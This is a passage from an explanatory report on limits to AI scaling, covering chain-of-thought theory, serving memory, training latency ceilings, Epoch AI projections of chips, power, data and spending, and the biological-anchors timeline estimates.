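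There is also no number of steps after which extra ones stop being useful. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that if a budget of steps is at least as long as the input, raising it to any power above 1, even 1.01, lets transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't. Earlier results linked written steps to the running time of an ordinary computer, but the link was so loose that they could only show an advantage over *n* steps when the budget grew to about *n*⁹. Le and colleagues tightened the gap by padding inputs with blank symbols. Unlike the limit on a single pass, their result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

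Writing out more steps requires more inference compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 10¹¹ FLOP for each token, so a thousand written steps take about 10¹⁴ FLOP. At 80 tokens per second, a thousand steps take 12.5 seconds and a million take about three and a half hours. This time is harder to reduce. Adding chips can't divide up the work, because each step depends on the token before it.

#### What the theorem implies in practice

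The theorem applies to sufficiently long inputs, and it doesn't give that length for any particular model. A transformer with many layers may still solve short versions of a problem. The theorem also concerns exact answers on every input, so a model could still be right most of the time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that theorists also idealise by letting the input grow without limit, while a real model has a fixed context window, for example 256,000 tokens.

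Within a fixed window, a model can track many swaps with fairly few layers. It can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps and 18 rounds for 262,000. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can do this kind of tracking, and can work out whether a path connects two points in a network, if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. In its experiments, the depth needed to train a model successfully closely matched the theory. If each round takes a few layers, a model with 100 layers could in principle track the cups across its whole window in one pass. Nobody knows a shortcut like this for the grammar and rule-checking problems.

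The results therefore don't rule out multi-step reasoning in transformers, and they don't show that a trained model can solve anything a computer can by writing out its steps. The proofs show that suitable parameter values exist, but *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* leaves open whether training can find them.

The limit matters now for a model that has to answer a long serial problem immediately, but reasoning models already get around it by writing at length before they answer. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that for many important tasks, such as planning and predicting how a system will change, progress requires more serial computation, not just more computation overall. This is plausible, though some serial tasks may have useful versions that are easier to split up. The usual measure of scale, a count of FLOP, doesn't record how many operations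 had to wait for others, so two systems with equal compute can differ greatly in the problems they can solve.

### Memory and the speed of serving a model

A reasoning model has to generate tokens quickly because its written steps take time. In a 2026 LessWrong post, one analyst estimated how large a model can be without falling below a chosen speed. The estimates for later years depend on guesses about unreleased hardware.

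On each pass, chips read the parameters from stacks of fast memory next to the processor. In Nvidia's GB200, a stack holds 24 gigabytes and the processor reads it at 1 terabyte per second, so reading a full stack takes 24 milliseconds. Reading the whole rack's memory takes the same time because all the chips read at once.

A model too large for one rack needs several in a row, with the early layers in the first rack and later layers in the next. Each token has to pass through the racks in order, so the reading times add up. The analyst assumes that parameters fill half of the memory. The other half holds the record of earlier tokens that attention needs for each user's conversation. With *N* racks, each rack works on only one *N*th of the conversations at any moment, so reading these records takes half a full read in total, however many racks there are. If *t* is the time for a full read,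 then

time per pass = N × t/2 + t/2 = (N + 1) × t/2

At 80 tokens per second, a model has 12.5 milliseconds per token. Each pass can take longer if the system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. The analyst assumes that each pass yields three tokens, which allows 37.5 milliseconds per pass. A pass takes 36 milliseconds with two GB200 racks and 48 with three, so the limit is two racks. The two racks have almost 28 terabytes of memory. Half of that, at half a byte per 4-bit parameter, holds about 27 trillion parameters.

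The table compares this limit with the size the analyst expects developers to want, given the compute available for training. The later Nvidia generations are called Rubin and Feynman.

| Year | Hardware | Full read (ms) | Racks or servers in a row | Limit on parameters (trillions) | Size the training compute calls for (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 | 20 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
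| 2024 | H200 | 30 | 1 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | GB200 | 24 | 2 | 27 | 7.2 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | GB300 | 36 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | Rubin | 13 | 4 | 83 | 30 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra | 12–13 | 4 | 442 | 240 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | Feynman, first year | 16 | 3 | 1,700 | 650 | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | Feynman, second year | 14 | 4 | 2,900 | 790 | 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | No estimate | – | – | – | 1,400 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

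On these figures, the limit clearly restricts model size only in 2024, when developers could have trained models about four times as large as they could serve quickly. In 2023, the largest model they could train was about the same size as the largest they could serve quickly. In 2027, the limit would rule out a much sparser model of about 96 trillion parameters, but not the 30-trillion-parameter model in the table.

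This is another reason, besides the growth in demand, that model size fell after GPT-4. It can't fully explain the fall, because Erdil's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are well below even the 2024 limit. The limit may better explain the size of the open models. The analyst suggests that Chinese developers aim for about a trillion parameters because servers older than GB200 can serve models of that size well.

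The limit is also soft, since a developer can accept a slower model. The analyst thinks GPT-4.5 would have needed five servers in a row on the hardware available at its release, which would have capped its speed at 44 tokens per second. By the same formula, halving the target to 40 tokens per second would allow five GB200 racks instead of two and raise the limit from 27 trillion parameters to 69 trillion. Using 8-bit parameters would halve the limit.

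#### Where 240 trillion parameters comes from

The analyst projects model sizes from the electric power used for training, assuming that a developer devotes 300 megawatts to its largest model in 2026, 3 gigawatts in 2028 and 11 gigawatts in 2031. The analyst also assumes that each training run lasts three months and achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For 2026, this gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute, which is within the rough range for GPT-6 Astra.

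For 2028, the analyst assumes 30 times as many total parameters as active ones, and 240 training tokens for each active parameter. Spending 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at that ratio would take 3.7 trillion active parameters and about 900 trillion tokens. But the analyst assumes only 200 trillion different tokens exist, 4.5 times too few. The analyst makes up the difference equally by enlarging the model and repeating the text, using 2.1 times as many active parameters and 2.1 passes over the text. This gives 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion total parameters. The same steps for 2031 give 48 trillion active parameters, 1.4 quadrillion total parameters and almost four passes.

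The projected jump from 10 trillion parameters to 240 trillion suggests faster growth in training compute than the projection contains. At the same sparsity and tokens per parameter, a model 24 times as large would take 576 times as much compute, but projected compute rises only 15-fold between 2026 and 2028. Most of the growth in size that this increase doesn't explain comes from sparsity, which rises from 8 to 30, and from the shortage of text. Over the full five years, projected compute grows 2.8-fold a year, well below the recent rate of fivefold.

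#### Objections to the projection

Spreading a model's experts across many racks that work in parallel, as DeepSeek did with V3, could relax the limit because the racks would no longer have to work one after another. The analyst accepts that this is possible but doubts that the links between racks are fast enough for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters.

Another commenter objected to the number of tokens per parameter. Newer experiments suggest that the best ratio rises with compute, in which case developers would want smaller models trained on more text. The commenter plotted the Chinchilla formula's errors on those experiments and found they were clearly not random. The analyst expects the ratio to stay roughly stable but has little direct evidence, since the experiments stop at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and the projected runs would use millions of times more compute.

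The same commenter pointed out that nobody outside the companies knows how much text they have, and that images, video and users' code could add a lot. The result is fairly sensitive to the amount of data. With 400 trillion unique tokens instead of 200 trillion, the 2028 model would have about 170 trillion parameters.

Hardware delays could have a larger effect. The limit of 442 trillion parameters for 2028 depends on a new and much larger Nvidia rack, and one commenter mentioned a report that it would not arrive with Rubin Ultra. If developers had only the 2027 racks, the limit would stay near 83 trillion and again constrain model size.

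The projection for 2026 is the most credible because it depends on the fewest assumptions about future hardware and data. Its figure of 10 trillion parameters matches the unconfirmed figure for Claude Mythos. The projections for 2028 onwards are more useful as evidence that memory probably won't stop models from growing much larger. Cost may limit growth more than memory does. The analyst estimates that the 240-trillion-parameter model would cost users $33 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

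### Communication and the largest possible training run

Training also has to finish in a reasonable time. A developer who wants to use more compute within three months needs more chips, and each chip then gets a smaller piece of the work. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how far developers can scale this way before the chips spend too much time waiting for data.

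#### Why efficiency falls near 10²⁸ FLOP

Most of the computation in training is multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes *n*³ multiplications, but the chip only has to move about 3*n*² numbers. Halving *n* cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip moves twice as much data per multiplication. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte. With 8-bit numbers, it needs matrices with at least about 900 rows to keep its arithmetic units fully used.

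Developers have four ways to divide the work among chips. They can give different text to different copies of the model, split each matrix, put different layers on different chips, or put different experts on different chips. Each method cuts some dimension of the problem into smaller pieces and requires the chips to exchange results. Combining methods is more efficient, but it only delays the point at which the pieces become too small.

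Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs to find the size at which chips fell below 80% of the speed a single chip can sustain. For dense models on H100s, this happened at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which their summary rounds to 10²⁸. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is also optimistic in some ways, because the simulated chips never fail and tokens spread evenly over the experts.

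Grok 4's estimated training compute is a fortieth of that threshold. Training runs would reach it in late 2027 if compute grew fivefold a year, or in late 2029 if it grew 2.4-fold a year.

#### The ceiling near 10³¹ FLOP

Beyond that point, a developer can still train faster by adding chips, though less efficiently. Latency, the minimum delay for any operation however small, eventually prevents any further speedup. A matrix multiplication on Nvidia's older A100 chip never took less than about 4.5 microseconds, and signals between chips take a similar time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume the two together take 9 microseconds.

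These delays add up because some steps have to wait for others. A model updates its parameters after each batch of text, and it can't start the next batch until the update is done. Within a batch, each layer has to wait for the one before. With 100 blocks of layers, two multiplications per block on the way forward and two on the way back, the calculation for a 90-day run is:

- Time per update: 400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds
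- Updates in 90 days: 2.2 billion
- Text, at 4 million tokens per batch: 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens
- Parameters, at 20 tokens each: 4.3 × 10¹⁴
- Compute: 6 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10¹⁵ = 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph round this ceiling to 10³¹ in their summary. A training run could not exceed it with any number of chips unless one of the assumptions changed. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the ceiling in early 2032.

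Training runs would probably hit other limits first. The largest run would need 43 times the 200 trillion tokens of text in the LessWrong projection, and even 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 H100 rental prices.

#### What would move the limits

Both limits are for three-month runs and rise with the square of the run's length. A nine-month run, about the longest that Epoch AI thinks makes economic sense, could use nine times as much compute, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP before efficiency falls and 2 × 10³² at the ceiling.

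Better hardware moves the point at which efficiency falls, but mainly when several things improve together. The NVLink listed in the table is Nvidia's fastest connection between chips. In the baseline, it links chips in groups of eight.

| Hardware | Efficient limit, dense models (FLOP) | Efficient limit, sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
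| NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 10³² |

Newer hardware has already made some of this progress. A GB200 rack joins 72 chip packages at high speed, so the threshold for H100s is probably too low for the systems developers now use. The LessWrong projection depends on a higher threshold, because it assumes that a run of 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031 would lose no efficiency.

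Larger batches could change the limits far more than better hardware could. Doubling the batch halves the number of updates for the same text, so the largest possible run grows fourfold. Halving a model's layers and making it wider would have the same effect. But bigger batches eventually stop helping. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how the model's parameters should change, and once that estimate is precise enough, adding more text to the batch hardly improves it.

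The batch size at which this happens seems to grow as models get better, but researchers disagree about how fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a tenfold increase in compute allows batches about 1.5 times as large. In 2024 DeepSeek reported a rate equivalent to about 2.1 times, which raises the efficient limit in the simulation from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, partly because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more text than is optimal for their size. The growth rate of the batch size is the weakest part of the calculation, because the difference between these two estimates changes the limit by a factor of over 100,000.

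A developer could also train one model at several sites, so that no single site would have to power the whole run. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis of a single cluster, a dense model at the 2 × 10²⁸ threshold has about 13 trillion parameters and updates every 0.12 seconds. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so sites could exchange results once per update without much delay. They couldn't split individual layers between them, because that would require an exchange thousands of times faster.

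The amount of data is the larger problem. With 16-bit numbers, two sites would each have to send the other about 26 terabytes for every update, or over 200 terabytes per second. Each site could instead train alone for 500 updates, or about a minute, before the two average their results. That would cut the traffic to about 0.4 terabytes per second, but averaging copies that have diverged might lose some of what they learned.

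Training across sites wouldn't remove the latency ceiling either. Each site still has to make its updates in order, and splitting the text between sites reduces the number of updates only in the way a larger batch does. The gain from extra sites therefore also depends on how large batches can get before increasing them further stops helping.

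## Projections of chips, power, data and money

Even if training compute grew fivefold a year, training runs wouldn't reach the latency ceiling until about 2032. Developers could run short of chips, electricity, text or money well before then. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of these supplies could support by the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible.

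| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips.

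The study tested growth of fourfold a year, not fivefold. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would reach 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2030, which is 17 times the study's main figure of 2 × 10²⁹ and above the top of its range for the power constraint. Starting from the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, growth of only 3.0× to 3.9× a year would reach the main figure. The study therefore supports continued rapid growth, but at a slower rate than the recent trend.

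### Chips

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not brought in any revenue by July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips were still growing quickly, doubling between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

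These figures are close to what the 2024 study expected. It assumed that the number of chips made would grow by 30 to 100% a year and that new chips would be 44% faster each year, which together give growth of 1.9× to 2.9× a year. It also cited forecasts that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and closely related H200s that year. As the study projected, production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

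The installed stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, faster than sales. This can't last unless sales speed up. The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so customers bought about 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5× a year, customers will buy 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. The stock would then grow 2.7× in 2026 and 2.6× in 2027, and its growth rate would keep falling towards 2.5×.

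On that path, the world would have about 137 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. According to the 2024 study, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million of them, or a fifth of a world supply of 100 million. The supply could therefore be large enough about three years early, and chips look like less of a constraint than they did in 2024.

H100-equivalents are an imperfect measure because they are based on the peak speeds in chip makers' specifications (*AI chip sales*) and ignore memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6×. If developers can serve their users with fewer chips, they have more left for training.

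### Power and data centres

The study estimated power needs by scaling up from the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, coarser 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Power would then rise only about 200-fold (5,000 ÷ 24), to about 6 gigawatts.

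Epoch AI projected that US data centres would have 90 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, with 30 left for AI. It guessed that the best-supplied company would get a third of those 30 gigawatts and use 80% of its share, about 8 gigawatts, for one training run.

Companies now plan to reach that level much sooner. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, at least as much as the study projected for the leading company in 2030. The first single site has also reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, one site could power the 6-gigawatt run in late 2028.

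Electricity costs less than chips. The study estimated that building and running gas plants would add about 20% to the cost of a cluster of H100s, and 40% by 2030, because a dollar's worth of chips would use more power by then. Delays are the bigger problem. New transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants had recently waited five years for a grid connection. Companies have so far worked around these delays, and Epoch AI finds that they can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years.

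The computing power of the largest site has grown faster than its electricity use because chips have become more efficient. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5× a year, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing 1.6× a year. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year. The latest estimate for the current largest site, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

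Epoch AI expects three sites to break the record in turn by January 2028:

| Site | Owner or user | Expected date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not identified | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
| Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 | 3.7 million |

Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be only about 2.2× a year. Epoch AI's records cover an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so they may omit a larger project. But a site opening in early 2028 should already be under construction.

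Suppose Meta used all of Hyperion for one nine-month training run at 40% of peak speed. With 16-bit arithmetic, the run would total about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by October 2028, or growth of 3.7× a year since Grok 4. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, growth would be 4.6× a year. Growth of 5× a year through 2028 would therefore probably require a developer to train across several sites.

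### The leading labs' share of the world's compute

A developer's training runs can grow faster than the world's chip supply as long as the developer keeps getting a larger share of the chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates how long this can last.

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. While this capacity roughly tripled each year, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 400,000 and then 1.7 million, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, a slower rate than OpenAI's. The figures for other companies are less certain.

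| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Disclosed power capacity |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo and one large Amazon site |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Known data centres |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 million | Google's split between its cloud business and other uses |
| Meta's AI lab | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates |
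| World, in operation | 12 to 16 million | Chip sales, less three to six months for installation |

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips, and all five developers combined had less than half. The rest ran other companies' language models, social media recommendation systems, image generators and many other workloads.

If the two leaders' computing power grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, their share rises by a third each year:

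share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. The result depends heavily on the growth rates, and the sales figures suggest that the world's stock will soon grow more slowly than threefold.

| Starting share | Labs' growth per year | World's growth per year | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (two labs) | 4× | 3× | Late 2030 |
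| 20% (two labs) | 4× | 2.5× | End of 2028 |
| 20% (two labs) | 5× | 2.5× | End of 2027 |
| 45% (five labs) | 4× | 3× | End of 2027 |

After that, the labs' compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. It may slow down sooner, because cloud companies have promised many of the remaining chips to other customers in long contracts. Anthropic got around this by agreeing to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in 2026, which suggests spare capacity was already scarce.

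Josh You warns that two years of figures aren't enough to establish a trend. OpenAI seems to expect slower growth. If it has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown 2.5× a year, and its computing power perhaps 3.4×.

Developers could also keep enlarging their final training runs by giving them a larger share of compute. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Raising that share to 40% over four years would multiply the size of final runs by a further 1.4 a year, though it would leave less compute for the experiments that improve training methods. There may be less room to raise the share than the OpenAI figure implies, since Epoch AI estimates that training already uses about a third of AI power, with experiments and inference using the rest.

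### What continued growth would cost

Once the labs' share stops rising, their growth depends on the world buying more chips. Performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a year since 2023, so for the computing power of new chips to grow fourfold each year, spending must grow 2.7× a year (4 ÷ 1.49). Josh You takes $1 trillion as a possible level of AI capital spending in 2027. The table projects spending from that figure, assuming for simplicity that buildings and other equipment cost a fixed share of the total.

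| Growth in new computing power | Growth in spending | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | None | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2× | 1.3× | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| 2.5× | 1.7× | $1.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| 4× | 2.7× | $2.7 trillion | $7.2 trillion | $19 trillion |
| 5× | 3.4× | $3.4 trillion | $11 trillion | $38 trillion |

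A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so fourfold growth would require spending equal to nearly a fifth of today's output by 2030. Josh You concludes that this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. In the 2024 study's optimistic case, workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace much of their labour would justify investments of trillions of dollars. That argument could justify the spending in the 2.5× row, but the spending in the 5× row would equal more than half of all wages each year.

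So far, the large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, the rate needed for 2.5× growth in new computing power. But in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep spending at the same pace. In a later study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

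Compute would still increase if spending stopped growing, because companies would keep adding better chips to the ones they had. If chip sales stayed flat in dollars from 2026, the world's stock of compute would grow about 1.9× in 2027 and 1.6× in 2030.

### How long a run should last

Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have also contributed 1.4× a year to the growth in compute, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×.

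Longer runs have a cost, because a developer who starts early is committed to older chips and methods. Suppose the two together improve at a continuous rate *r*, and the developer wants the best model by a fixed date. A run of length *L* started *L* years before that date, so its effective compute is proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and chip performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold, so *r* is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is therefore 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

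Because those rates are uncertain, Epoch AI puts the best length for a training run at between 6.1 and 14.2 months. It expects runs to reach the best length around May 2027, though this could happen any time between August 2025 and September 2029. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best length, and runs would reach it sooner. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, it would be 4.6 months.

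If training runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but that would use up their share of the world's supply faster.

### The stock of text and its substitutes

The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text without duplicates. Counting only collections that researchers have already compiled could lower the figure to 100 trillion, and including private data could raise it to 3,000 trillion. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, which would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that amount in 2028.

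Text could become scarce much sooner, because developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens of text per active parameter. At that ratio, developers would use up 500 trillion tokens in a run of only 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly above the top of the range for GPT-6 Astra. But they can instead train larger models on the same text or go over it several times, and reinforcement learning requires problems to solve rather than more web pages.

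Images and video could roughly double the supply of training data. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It counted each image or second of video as 22 text tokens, based on an efficient way of encoding pictures, which gives about 400 trillion tokens. This conversion rate is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 290 tokens. A larger problem is that pictures may not help much with reasoning, and the BabyLM experiments found little benefit from them at a small scale.

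Developers can also use models to generate new training text. In the study's example, a model generates the text to train a successor with ten times its training compute. The first model reasons step by step, which takes ten times as much compute per token but, by Epoch AI's earlier estimate, raises the quality of its output to the successor's level. Generating the text then takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total compute needed doubles. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that doubling equals about five months of growth.

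Training on model-generated data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the bad ones. When the study came out, nobody had shown that it worked for pretraining at the largest scale, and errors could build up if models learned mostly from one another. Still, a shortage of text seems more likely to make training less efficient than to stop it.

### What profit would justify

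Developers may be able to keep growing and still find that it doesn't pay. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out how fast a company should increase its training spending if it wants the most profit. They assume that one company has a monopoly. It can charge a price per token of

p = ω f(q) − δt

where *q* is the quality of the model and *t* the number of tokens sold. The constants ω and δ set how much customers pay for quality and how fast the price falls as the company sells more. Quality depends on the number of parameters *n* and training tokens *d*:

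q = min(a n^α, b d^β)

Because of the minimum, adding only parameters or only text achieves nothing. The constants *a* and *b* rise as training methods improve. The company pays the market price for compute and uses the usual 6nd FLOP for training and 2nt FLOP for serving.

The answer depends mostly on *f*, which describes how much more customers will pay for a better model. If *f* is the logarithm of quality, each further improvement is worth less, and the published limit on profitable growth is 4.11× a year. If customers pay in proportion to quality, the published limit is 7.59×, though the paper's formula gives 8.6×. Hao and Merrill compare these limits with fivefold yearly growth in training compute and conclude that developers are increasing compute too fast unless customers value each further improvement almost as much as the last.

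The paper applies limits on spending in dollars to the fivefold growth in FLOP, but training costs have grown more slowly, by about 3.5× a year. It also overstates progress in methods. A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency means that the same quality takes a third of the compute, but Hao and Merrill triple the product of *a* and *b*, which multiply quality itself. With their exponent of 0.3, that would cut the compute needed for the same quality about 39-fold. The table corrects both problems and uses the newer figure of 1.49× a year for performance per dollar.

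| What customers pay for quality | Published limit | Corrected limit on spending growth | Same limit in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less for each further improvement (logarithm) | 4.11× | 2.1× | 3.1× |
| In proportion to quality | 7.59× | 3.4× | 5.0× |

On these figures, fivefold growth is barely profitable in the more favourable case and clearly too fast in the other. If chips stopped improving, the corrected limits would fall to between 1.4× and 1.6× a year. If text ran out, profitable spending would be proportional to the square of the amount of text, divided by performance per dollar. With text growing only about 7% a year, profitable spending on training would then fall each year.

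The model leaves out competition, which could push companies to spend more than a monopolist would, at least while investors accept losses. It also leaves out the possibility that better AI models speed up research on chips and algorithms. The profit limits are therefore a better guide to what companies can sustain than to what they will do in the next year or two.

### Growth rates for 2027 to 2030

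| Assumption | Average growth per year | Increase over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip spending stays flat, and runs keep a constant share of the world's compute | 1.7× | 8-fold |
| Chip sales keep growing 2.5×, and runs keep a constant share | 2.5× | 40-fold |
| Leading labs grow fourfold for two years, then 2.5× | 3.2× | 100-fold |
| The past trend continues without longer runs | 3.6× | 160-fold |
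| The past trend continues in full | 5× | 625-fold |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic than most of these calculations and considers it feasible for existing trends to continue until 2030. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown, and automated AI research as a possible cause of faster growth.

The evidence best supports training compute growing 2× to 4× a year. Growth will probably be near the top of that range in 2027 and 2028, while the leading labs can still take chips from other users, and lower afterwards. Fivefold growth is possible for a year or two, but sustaining it to 2030 would probably require AI to have already transformed the economy. Growth below 2× would mean that companies had almost stopped raising their spending on chips, or were using their compute for something other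 than larger training runs.

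## Forecasts built on the growth of compute

To predict a date from a growth rate, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute the best models use today and how much some future system would need.

years = log(compute needed ÷ compute today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A system that needs a million times today's compute is 8.6 years away if compute grows fivefold a year and 15 years away if it grows 2.5-fold. The compute such a system needs is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has built one.

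### Biological anchors

In the best-known attempt, Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, used the human brain as a guide. She asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did once many copies were running. Her six "anchors" are different ways of estimating how much compute this would take with 2020 methods. Epoch AI gives the medians and weights in its summary of the report:

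| Anchor | What sets the compute needed | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same computing speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
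| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. The horizon is the amount of experience a learner needs before it can tell whether a change helped or hurt. Someone learning to type finds out within seconds, while someone learning to run a company may wait years. Cotra considered the length of the horizon one of her largest uncertainties, and it alone moves the estimate by five orders of magnitude.

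Carlsmith's central estimate implies that a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP by about age 32. The lifetime anchor's median is 10,000 times that. Cotra raised it partly because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, and partly because a much lower figure would have implied that systems the size of AlphaStar had a good chance of being transformative, which they weren't. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

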